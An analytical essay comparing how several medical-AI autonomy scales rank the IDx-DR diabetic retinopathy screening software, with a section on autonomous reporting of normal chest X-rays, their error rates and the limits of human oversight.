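*Automated and Computer-Assisted Detection, Classification, and Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Leng and colleagues, 2020) presents a scale for retinopathy software with three levels: no autonomy, assistive and autonomous. The levels differ in how much oversight an expert has over the diagnostic decision. IDx-DR belongs at the autonomous level because no expert sees the photographs before the clinic gets the result. The paper almost certainly classifies it this way too, since it refers to the FDA's authorisation of "the first autonomous diagnostic AI".

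The paper treats autonomy as separate from the software's intended use, its design and the evidence for its accuracy. The amount of detail in the result, for instance, is part of the intended use. The simplest programs only separate people with no or minimal retinopathy from everyone else, while others grade the disease finely enough to plan treatment. Either kind could be autonomous, and EyeArt and IDx-DR get the same rank even though EyeArt's results are more detailed.

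Abramoff and colleagues also found little evidence that any combination of autonomy, accuracy and use is better than another, so a higher rank on their scale doesn't mean a better system. They do expect more validation as autonomy increases. The scale doesn't cover patient recruitment or referral.

Abràmoff's later papers use stronger language. In the 2021 commentary on informed consent, he and his colleagues call IDx-DR "a fully autonomous AI system". The word "fully" adds nothing on a scale whose top level is "autonomous", but a reader familiar with self-driving cars could take it to mean that the software works everywhere. In 2026, Hanhart and colleagues are more careful, adding that the software identifies people who need a specialist rather than giving a final diagnosis.

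Abràmoff had a commercial interest in the top rank, but researchers at Macquarie University in Australia reached the same conclusion with their own scale. In *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, Lyell and colleagues (2021) identified 49 devices that used machine learning to support clinicians and had FDA approval by February 2020. They classified each one from its official description and indications for use.

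| Level | How the device and the clinician divide the task | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Their work overlaps, and the clinician makes or confirms the decision | 23 |
| Autonomous information | The device supplies information, such as a measurement, and the clinician uses it to decide | 12 |
| Autonomous decision | The device supplies the decision, and the clinician or the device acts on it | 14 |

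Lyell and colleagues put IDx-DR in the top group. It was one of six devices, out of 49, that reported whether a patient had a disease. The other five were all classed as assistive because their indications left the final decision to a clinician or limited how far the clinician could rely on the result.

Most of the other devices in the top group are triage tools. They flag scans with signs of a stroke or another emergency so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The radiologist still makes the diagnosis, but the tool decides by itself which scans to flag. A device reaches the top level of this scale if it completes its own task alone, however small the task, so IDx-DR has the same rank as software that only reorders a reading list.

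Two researchers rated the devices separately and agreed almost perfectly on the levels, so the scale is easy to apply. But it rates devices by the manufacturer's instructions to clinicians, which clinicians may not follow. A doctor who accepts every result from an assistive program without looking at the scan is using it as an autonomous one.

The same study also recorded how far each device goes through four stages of a decision: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. IDx-DR is at the top by another of the study's measures, but by this one it reaches only the third stage, along with 28 other devices. Two devices reach the fourth, including one that captures a heart ultrasound automatically once the picture is good enough.

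A high rank on this scale doesn't determine who is liable. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* gives IDx-DR as the example of an autonomous decision, because general practitioners can refer patients without interpreting the photographs. It reports Lyell's view that decisions made with such devices should always be the clinician's responsibility, but Abràmoff's definition of autonomous AI requires the creator to accept liability.

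### What the result tells the clinic to do

The AMA maintains CPT, the set of codes that US clinics use for billing. An appendix sorts AI services into three categories so that applicants for a new code know how to describe it. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, only one code had an AI category when the panel first saw this taxonomy in 2021, and the panel has since accepted 43.

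The AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) defines three categories of software by the work the machine does. Assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyses or measures it, and autonomous software interprets it and reaches a conclusion without a physician's involvement at the time. Its example of autonomous software is retinal imaging under code 92229, the code for IDx-DR and its competitors.

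In May 2026, the AMA revised the definitions in *CPT Appendix S* so that the category depends on the software's output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software supplies data without a score or classification. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion from it. Autonomous software draws a conclusion, and its output should establish a definitive diagnosis or recommend specific management.

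IDx-DR still fits the autonomous category, mainly because it gives an instruction to refer the patient, and a specific recommendation for management is enough to qualify. Its finding, "mtmDR detected", is weaker support because it is a classification, which augmentative software can also produce. The FDA also describes the result as a screening diagnosis, so it is debatable whether the diagnosis is definitive.

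The AMA divides the autonomous category further, into three levels:

- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or a course of action, and a physician or other qualified professional has to decide whether to follow it.
- **Level II:** the recommendation will take effect unless someone stops it, and the software must give them a reasonable chance to do so, for example with an alert.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action itself and continues unless a professional intervenes.

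Level I is the obvious inference for retinal imaging, although the AMA's 2025 example doesn't give it a level. CPT Assistant's *Reporting Remote Retinal Imaging Procedures in 2021* (2021) describes the code as covering an immediate report "for care-management recommendations at the point of care". The software recommends a referral, but a person has to make it. This puts IDx-DR at the lowest level of the AMA's highest category.

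Level I fits positive results better than negative ones. A referral requires someone to act, but in practice a patient with a negative result goes home unless someone objects, somewhat like a Level II recommendation. Negative results still belong in Level I under the AMA's wording because the software doesn't initiate any action, but a clinician has less reason to think about a recommendation that requires nothing from her that day.

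The rank could also change while the algorithm, photographs, threshold and error rate stayed the same. Suppose a clinic's record system booked a specialist appointment after every positive result and alerted a physician, who had a day to cancel it. The combined system would be at Level II. If the system booked the appointment at once and a physician could cancel it later, it would be at Level III.

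Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a policy blog, argues that the AMA's categories are logically unstable because they mix several ways of classifying software. The criticism is fair, since the AMA separates assistive from augmentative software by the kind of output, but separates both from autonomous software partly by whether a physician is involved. These criteria happen to agree for IDx-DR, but they would be harder to apply to software that gave the same yes-or-no result and left the referral decision to a doctor.

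### Level 4 or level 5?

The best-known autonomy scale, from the engineering standards body SAE International, ranks cars' driving systems from no automation to full automation. A level 4 car can drive unaided within set conditions, such as one part of a city in good weather, while a level 5 car can do so everywhere. *Self-driving doctors?*, an AuntMinnie article on what medicine could learn from the car industry, likewise describes levels 3 and 4 as restricted to certain environments and full autonomy as unrestricted.

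Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020) adapted this idea for medicine in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*. They thought that the usual division into assistive and autonomous software was too coarse and proposed five levels. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a Harvard research programme's summary of the proposal, calls it a risk-based model. The level depends on three things:

- who is responsible for monitoring medical events and responding to them
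- who is expected and available to make the decision if the software can't
- how specific the medical field, health system and patient population are

At level 3, a clinician is the backup operator, and liability for an error depends on whether the software made it or the clinician made it after taking over. At level 5, the software can work autonomously in any medical setting. Bitterman's team thought nobody was likely to achieve this safely in the near term, because developers have to repeat the clinical evaluation for each new field and population. Level 4 would then suit software that works without a clinician as backup but only in a limited setting, as on the driving scale.

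By this reasoning, IDx-DR is at level 4, though this is an inference. Its setting is clearly limited, because the label restricts it to certain adults with diabetes and to one camera. The other two criteria are harder to judge.

IDx-DR is arguably level 3 because it refers patients with unreadable photographs to a person, much as a level 3 car prompts the driver to take over. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal analysis, has a middle category for systems that make medical decisions but request human input in certain cases. IDx-DR could fit that category, especially in a clinic with many unreadable photographs, such as the one in Karlsburg.

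Level 4 is still the better fit on Bitterman's scale. The driver of a level 3 car has to stay ready because she may have to take over within seconds, whereas nobody has to stand by while IDx-DR analyses the photographs. If it can't give a result, it stops, and the patient can usually wait safely for an appointment. The primary care physician usually couldn't take over the diagnosis, and no specialist is expected to check a negative result.

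The case for level 4 is weakest on the criterion of responding to medical events, because IDx-DR detects the disease but responds only with an instruction. The software meets the criterion if responding means deciding what should happen next, which it does alone. One could deny it level 4, however, on the grounds that responding means arranging care, which a person does.

*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Wellnhofer, 2022) ranks the device higher, citing Bitterman's paper to say that IDx-DR automates a process in medical imaging at "the most advanced autonomy level (full automation)". This is wrong on Bitterman's scale, which reserves level 5 for software that works in any medical setting. IDx-DR's label, which Wellnhofer quotes, limits which patients the software can test.

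Once the clinic has submitted usable photographs, the software analyses them without any human help. Wellnhofer may have meant that this process, rather than the device, is fully automated, but level 4 already means that. Levels 4 and 5 differ in where the software can work, not in how much human help it gets there.

The ACCESS trial and the Karlsburg studies support Bitterman's view that each new setting needs its own evaluation. IDx-DR had lower specificity in young people than in the adults of the 2018 trial, though the reference standards differed. In Karlsburg, it gave far fewer results without retakes and dilating drops. A level 5 system would have to work for all these patients and clinics.

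A medical device is unlikely to reach level 5 under current regulation. The FDA authorises a device for a stated use in stated patients, and a device for every setting would need evidence from every setting. Level 5 may be useful as a warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't help a clinic choose between products. The range of uses and patients covered by a device's label matters more for that choice. AEYE-DS, for example, would also be at level 4, but its handheld camera can work in places where a desktop camera is impractical.

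Another gap in Bitterman's scale is that none of its three criteria concerns how much harm a wrong decision could do. This gap matters more because the scale is supposed to measure risk. Wellnhofer describes a related objection from American radiology associations, which questioned whether IDx-DR is a good model for autonomous imaging software because it recommends a referral rather than treatment. A program that chose cancer treatment for a narrow group of patients could also be at level 4, but its mistakes could be far more dangerous.

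The same software can also be at a lower level while clinicians supervise it than afterwards. Bitterman's team recommend a supervised pilot in which clinicians act as backup. According to Wellnhofer, ChestLink, a European program for reading chest X-rays, follows a similar sequence. Its maker first audits a hospital's old images, and radiologists then validate the program's reports before it starts reporting alone on the images it can handle.

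### Who carries out the decision

Some scales give less weight to the diagnosis and more to what happens next. *IEC/TR 60601-4-1*, a 2017 technical report on autonomy in medical electrical equipment, separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes this scheme in relation to surgical robots but doesn't apply it to retinal screening, so its application here is an inference.

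| Function | Who performs it when a clinic uses IDx-DR |
|---|---|
| Generate options | People, in advance: the developers fixed the three possible results and the instruction for each |
| Select an option | The software, for each patient |
| Execute the option | Clinic staff, the patient and the specialist |
| Monitor | Shared: the software checks the photographs, and people check whether the patient gets care |

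IDx-DR performs one function entirely, shares another and leaves two to people. One could count "generate" differently, since the software's lesion detectors produce the findings that the final decision depends on, but the system would still not execute anything. This profile is more informative than a single number because it shows a buyer which work her staff would still have to do. It is less useful for ranking devices, since there is no obvious way to compare one that only selects with one that only executes.

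Nagy and Haidegger also propose scoring a surgical system separately on its independence, the difficulty of its task and the complexity of its environment. Applied loosely to screening, the idea explains how IDx-DR can seem both impressive and modest. It is highly independent, but it works in a simple environment that people have prepared, with the patient sitting still in front of a known camera. Most research on robot-assisted surgery aims for less independence, with the surgeon supervising, but the robot has to handle soft tissue that moves and bleeds.

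The lowest rank comes from a scale based on control. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from a society of regulatory professionals, distinguishes three types:

- Under *direct control*, the AI performs a task and then waits for a person to act before it continues.
- Under *supervisory control*, the AI decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Under *no control*, the AI decides and acts by itself, and nobody can intervene in time. RAPS also calls these devices autonomous.

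IDx-DR delivers its result and takes no further action, so the simplest inference is that it belongs under direct control, the bottom of the scale. A pacemaker-like device that detected a dangerous heart rhythm and gave a shock within seconds would be at the top. The difference reflects time, since someone usually has weeks to change the plan for a patient with retinopathy but not for one whose heart has stopped pumping.

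RAPS allows for hybrids, in which people have different types of control over different functions. This may describe IDx-DR better, because nobody in the clinic can change the disease result but people directly control the referral. The hybrid label also avoids the absurd conclusion that IDx-DR gives clinicians as much control as a program that only marks suspicious spots for them to judge.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) extends the idea of rating functions separately. It proposes levels from 0 to 5 and rates tasks rather than whole devices. At level 2, the software makes recommendations that a clinician has to approve. Level 3 is the first at which it carries out a task, with a clinician able to interrupt. At level 5, it perceives, decides and acts without supervision, but only within a tightly limited setting.

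Applying this scale to IDx-DR as a whole would make the criteria conflict. The software only informs the clinic, which suggests level 2, but no clinician has to approve its diagnosis, which suggests a higher level. Rating the tasks separately removes much of this conflict. Analysing the photographs would be close to level 5, and making the referral would be level 0. Both ratings are inferences, and Shujaat says nobody has yet validated the framework.

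Shujaat's level 5 also shows why the phrase "full automation" is unreliable. Bitterman's team uses it for software that works in any medical setting, while Shujaat uses it for software that works without real-time supervision in a narrow one. IDx-DR's image analysis can therefore be close to level 5 on one scale even though IDx-DR is not a level 5 device on the other.

### The same device on eight scales

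The table applies each scale to IDx-DR as its US label describes it.

| Scale | Criterion | Placement of IDx-DR | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramoff and colleagues, three levels | How much an expert oversees the diagnostic decision | Autonomous, the top level (authors' view) | No expert reviews the images before the result |
| Lyell and colleagues, three levels | How the device and the clinician divide the task | Autonomous decision, the top level (authors' classification) | The clinic can act on the result without reading the photographs |
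| AMA, three categories, the last with three levels | What the output is and what a professional must do with it | Autonomous (AMA's own example in 2025); Level I, the lowest of its levels (inferred) | The software reaches a conclusion, but someone has to decide whether to follow the recommendation |
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, five levels | Who monitors and responds, who is the backup, and how specific the setting is | Level 4 (inferred) | No clinician stands by to make the diagnosis, but the label limits the patients and the camera |
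| *A health-conformant reading*, three levels | Whether a person has to contribute to the decision | Full automation when there is a disease result; arguably partial overall (inferred) | Patients with unreadable photographs need a person to make the diagnosis |
| *IEC/TR 60601-4-1*, four functions | Who generates, selects, executes and monitors options | Autonomous in selecting, shared in monitoring (inferred) | People set the options in advance and carry out the one the software selects |
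| RAPS, three types of control | Whether a person can intervene in time | Direct control, the lowest, or a hybrid (inferred) | The software waits for people to act, but they can't change its disease result |
| Shujaat, six levels | How much of each task the clinician delegates, and under what oversight | Close to level 5 for analysing the images, level 0 for the referral (inferred) | The software analyses the photographs unsupervised but doesn't arrange care |

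## Is it full autonomy if people do everything around the result?

IDx-DR ranks high on some autonomy scales and low on others mainly because the scales differ on whether the work around a decision counts. IDx-DR is about as autonomous as diagnostic software can be if only the decision counts, but it relies on staff for almost every other step, so it can't be fully autonomous if that work counts too.

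### The case for the label

Abràmoff defines autonomy as a property of a decision. IDx-DR makes its decision without human review, so that decision is autonomous under his definition, even though staff do work before and after it.

Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports a debate at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued there that a chest X-ray is a data point, like a white blood cell count, and that no pathologist re-verifies each count. Jha was discussing chest X-rays, so applying the comparison to retinal screening extends his argument. A clinician decides who needs a blood test, a nurse draws the blood, and the clinician acts on the number, but none of this makes the cell count itself less automated.

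The comparison with a blood analyser shows that a test can be fully automatic even if people do everything before and after it, but it doesn't show that the machine makes a diagnosis. The same white cell count can mean different things in different patients, and a doctor has to interpret it. IDx-DR's result includes the interpretation and the next step, so the software does more than a blood analyser.

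A stronger argument compares IDx-DR with human graders. A grader in England doesn't invite patients to screening, photograph their retinas or treat them, and she may never meet them. We still say she graded the photographs. If the decision is still her own, IDx-DR's decision can also be fully autonomous when people do those other tasks.

### The case against it

Hanhart and colleagues accept the word "autonomous" only for the moment of care. They describe retinal imaging as a bounded field that depends mostly on recognising patterns in standardised images. Most of medicine also requires the patient's account, her social circumstances and her other illnesses. On this view, IDx-DR gives one yes-or-no result from four photographs, and calling that "full autonomy in diagnosis" is a great overstatement.

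This objection is right about the word "diagnosis" but doesn't defeat the word "autonomous", because software can answer a small question entirely alone.

The more serious objection to calling IDx-DR fully autonomous is that it relies on staff to exclude some patients. People with symptoms and pregnant women are among those for whom a false negative would be most dangerous, and the software can't recognise either group from the photographs. The safety of its decisions therefore depends partly on difficult decisions that staff have already made. IDx-DR also can't look for a patient, operate a camera or treat an eye, but this is a weak objection on its own because it applies equally to the human grader.

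Even with the exclusions, the software makes its decision without a person. But the exclusions make "fully" misleading, because a reader could take it to mean that the software is safe for anyone with diabetes.

### Following a mistake in each direction

If the software wrongly reports that a healthy woman has mtmDR, a specialist will examine her retina, find nothing and send her home, provided she attends her appointment. If it wrongly clears a woman who has the disease, nobody is due to look at her retina until her next screening, and nobody will look then either if the clinic uses the same software. The first person to notice may be an eye doctor she visits for another reason or after her vision has changed.

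The list of risks in the FDA's 2018 summary, on Innolitics, reflects this difference. The agency relied on clinical testing, software checks and a protocol for later changes to guard against both kinds of error. For false negatives, the more dangerous error, it also added labelling, which is written advice that works only if the clinic and the patient follow it.

Sending only positive results to specialists is defensible because it focuses their time on the results most likely to be wrong. At 10% prevalence, about half of the positive results would be wrong, compared with fewer than 2% of the negative ones. But roughly five in six patients get a negative result that no person checks. Hanhart and colleagues suggest that 85% to 90% of the people screened may never meet a retinal specialist.

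Autonomy is therefore most complete for negative results, because the process then ends for a year, whereas patients with positive results are referred to a person. The software alone still determines who is referred, since nobody looks at the photographs first. Many patients miss the follow-up appointment, which leaves the software's result as their only assessment.

A programme in Navarre, Spain, gives some idea of what a person would add by checking the negative results too. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025) describe software they built for the four general practitioners (GPs) who grade photographs there. Since July 2020, the GPs have seen the software's recommendation before they assess the images. They agreed with at least 94.6% of its recommendations not to refer a patient, but their agreement with its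 recommendations to refer ranged from 23.4% to 86.6%. An ophthalmologist reviewed a sample of the referrals the GPs had rejected and judged 93% of them necessary.

When the GPs overruled a positive result, they were usually wrong. Their agreement with the negative results is harder to interpret, because the software may have been right or the GPs may simply have trusted it. Pinto and colleagues calculate that if the software had done this first stage of grading alone, people would have had to view fewer than a quarter of the examinations. The software would not have missed any sight-threatening case that a GP had referred. But that count leaves out cases that both the software and the GP missed, which matter most for autonomous use.

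### Which human tasks are oversight?

None of the published scales includes a simple test for oversight, but a reasonable one is whether the person can both recognise that the result is wrong and change what happens to the patient. Few of the human tasks around IDx-DR meet both conditions.

People choose the patient and take the photographs before there is a result to oversee. The software checks the operator's photographs and can reject them.

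The physician who receives the result usually doesn't meet the first part of the test. The main exception is when the patient has symptoms and so shouldn't have been screened. The physician's review is therefore mostly a second chance to catch a mistake in patient selection.

Wellnhofer discusses a related idea, *meaningful human control*, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and the fear that nobody will be accountable for what the weapons do. He writes that people who work with medical software need an accurate mental model of it. Such a model helps a physician decide whether to buy IDx-DR and whom to test with it. It doesn't help her judge an individual result, because even if she knows exactly how often the software misses disease, she can't tell whether it has missed this patient's.

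When a result is positive, a specialist meets both parts of the test for human oversight, since she can see the retina and overrule the finding. Graders who audit a sample of cleared photographs meet it for the patients in that sample, provided the clinic can call those patients back. Everyone else with a negative result gets almost no human oversight, even though people do plenty of work around the result.

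### Does rating each function separately settle it?

Shujaat rates tasks separately because the risk of autonomy depends on the task. In his example from dentistry, software could have the same autonomy when planning the stages of a set of tooth aligners as when preparing bone for surgery, but a mistake in the surgery would be much harder to reverse.

This approach resolves much of the dispute over IDx-DR. Both sides can agree that the software analyses the images without human help and that people make the referral. They no longer need to combine these facts into a single autonomy rank.

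People who call IDx-DR an example of full autonomy in diagnosis still have to say which functions "diagnosis" includes. They are right if it means deciding whether the photographs show more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy (mtmDR), but not if it means working out what is wrong with a patient's eyes, because the software can't consider most of the possible diagnoses.

The other disagreement is about positive and negative results. The same function produces both, so a rating by function gives them the same level, although a person will check a positive result and probably not a negative one. Shujaat considers reversibility, which comes close to capturing this difference because a false negative can be much harder to reverse than a false positive. A useful description would therefore rate each possible result as well as each function.

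"Autonomous screening decision" accurately describes what IDx-DR does, whereas "fully autonomous diagnosis" is defensible only with an explanation that most readers won't see.

### What made retinal screening suitable

According to Wellnhofer, the American radiology associations that questioned IDx-DR as a model thought that a program's output could pose a much greater risk to patients in radiology, and that software combined with an expert's judgement was safer than software alone. Radiologists have a professional interest in that conclusion, but the objection is sound. The retinal case had several advantages that another diagnosis may lack:

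- **A narrow question.** The software looks for one disease above one threshold.
- **An agreed reference standard.** Researchers could measure its errors against trained graders who used an established scale.
- **A slow disease.** Most patients with a missed case have time before they lose sight.
- **A safe default.** A false alarm leads to an examination, not to treatment.
- **Repeat testing.** A patient whose disease gets worse has another chance of a correct result.

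The safe default limits the harm from false positives. The disease's slow progression and repeat testing limit the harm from false negatives, so software that issues only negative results depends heavily on both. Programs that report normal chest X-rays are a good test of this.

### Reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

These programs report some X-rays as normal without a radiologist and leave the rest for a radiologist to read. One of them, ChestLink, has European certification for this use. This is appealing in a country with too few radiologists. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) put the UK's shortfall at 30% and estimate that about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

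The question is much broader than IDx-DR's. To call a chest X-ray normal, the software has to rule out every abnormality the image might show. Of the 11 studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), those that gave a number covered between 9 and 75 kinds of abnormality. Nash and colleagues point out that "normal" has no agreed definition. An image that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might not be for a healthy young one, and an X-ray taken after surgery can show changes that doctors expect.

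The reference standard is also weaker. Many studies compare the software with radiologists' reports, but radiologists miss many abnormalities. In a Danish study that Vasilev's team include, the routine reports identified 72.3% of abnormal X-rays and the software 99.1%. A British evaluation of ChestLink used 82,761 clinical reports, which another program had sorted into categories, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Even in a sample that large, if the original report and ChestLink both missed a tumour, the comparison would count them as agreeing that the X-ray was normal.

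The table uses counts from Vasilev and colleagues, who calculated most of them from published percentages. The last two columns follow from those counts.

| Setting | X-rays | Abnormal | Abnormal X-rays the software missed | Share of all X-rays it cleared | Cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive examinations, Moscow | 575,549 | 45% (doubtful) | 290 (0.1%) | 55% | 1 in 1,088 |
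| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 749 (3.8%) | 71% | 1 in 1,250 |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 0.3% | 1,011 (33%) | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 61% | 299 (2.4%) | 29% | 1 in 20 |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 72% | 10 (0.9%) | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of its normal reports was wrong. The program in the Danish hospitals was much more sensitive, but one in 13 of its normal reports was wrong. These error rates differ because almost everyone in the Indian study was healthy, while most people in the Danish study were not. The review lists the Danish program as having cleared 28% of the X-rays, but that is the percentage of normal X-rays it cleared. It cleared only 130 of all 1,529 X-rays.

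The Moscow figures need particular caution. Yuriy Vasilev led both that study and the review, which treats the study's results as the practical benchmark. The study reported no false alarms among 315,201 normal X-rays. It also classed 45% of people at preventive examinations as abnormal, although the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The simplest explanation is that the study counted as abnormal every X-ray the software flagged, which would make false alarms impossible. The 290 misses are more informative, provided someone carefully checked the X-rays the software cleared.

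Vasilev's team overstate their evidence when they conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. They rate the certainty of that evidence as low, and only two of the 11 studies were prospective. Their pooled specificity of 94.8% has a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%, which is too wide to plan a service around.

In the IDx-DR trial, about 1 in 23 negative results was wrong, close to the Singapore figure. The main difference from retinal screening is what happens after a negative result. A hospital patient may have pneumonia or a collapsed lung, which can become dangerous within hours or days, and nobody routinely schedules another X-ray in case the first result was wrong.

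Not every missed abnormality is dangerous. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that in a later Danish study the software often made fewer critical misses than physicians did. The study included 1,961 patients at four hospitals, according to RSNA. This is encouraging, because a hospital should care more about critical misses than about total misses.

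Hospital patients also have a safeguard that people in retinal screening lack, because a clinician has usually ordered the X-ray in response to symptoms and can keep investigating after a normal report. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan. But the example also shows that the image alone isn't always enough. IDx-DR needs only photographs, whereas under UK rules a chest X-ray report has to cover what the findings imply for the patient.

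The safe default is the only condition that chest X-rays meet better than retinal screening does. A false alarm sends the image to a radiologist who would have read it anyway, so the patience makes no extra trip. But these referrals also mean the software saves less work. Nash's team cite studies in which programs set to catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays cleared only 28% to 67% of the normal ones. They also warn that a flag could bias the radiologist towards finding something and lead to unnecessary tests.

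Chest X-rays of mostly healthy people therefore resemble retinal screening far more than chest X-rays in hospitals do. Warren Gefter, who argued against Jha in the RSNA debate, reached a similar position. He opposed fully autonomous interpretation but thought software did well at identifying normal X-rays and at screening for tuberculosis where the disease is common and resources are scarce. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports an informal poll in which 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. Much of the case against autonomy concerned programs that write whole reports. Eun Kyoung Hong, a radiologist at Stanford, estimated that 15% to 20% of such reports contain unsupported statements. This objection doesn't apply to a program that only sorts X-rays into normal and not normal, because it doesn't write reports.

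According to Nash and colleagues, UK radiation rules require a human to sign off each report, so autonomous reporting is currently illegal there. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Recent FDA decisions have involved software that helps clinicians. *Qure.ai's Chest X-Ray Reporting Tool Receives Additional FDA Clearances* (DAIC, 2026) describes a program that marks suspicious areas for physicians. *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes one that drafts preliminary reports, although the designation isn't a clearance.

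If a country allows autonomous reporting, hospitals will lose the routine audits in which radiologists compare their readings. Nash's team suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. At the Danish error rate, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 abnormal X-rays, enough for a hospital to notice a serious problem. In a screening programme with an error rate of one in 1,000, the same sample would probably contain none. Autonomous reporting is easiest to justify in mass screening, but audits there need the largest samples to show whether the software is still working.
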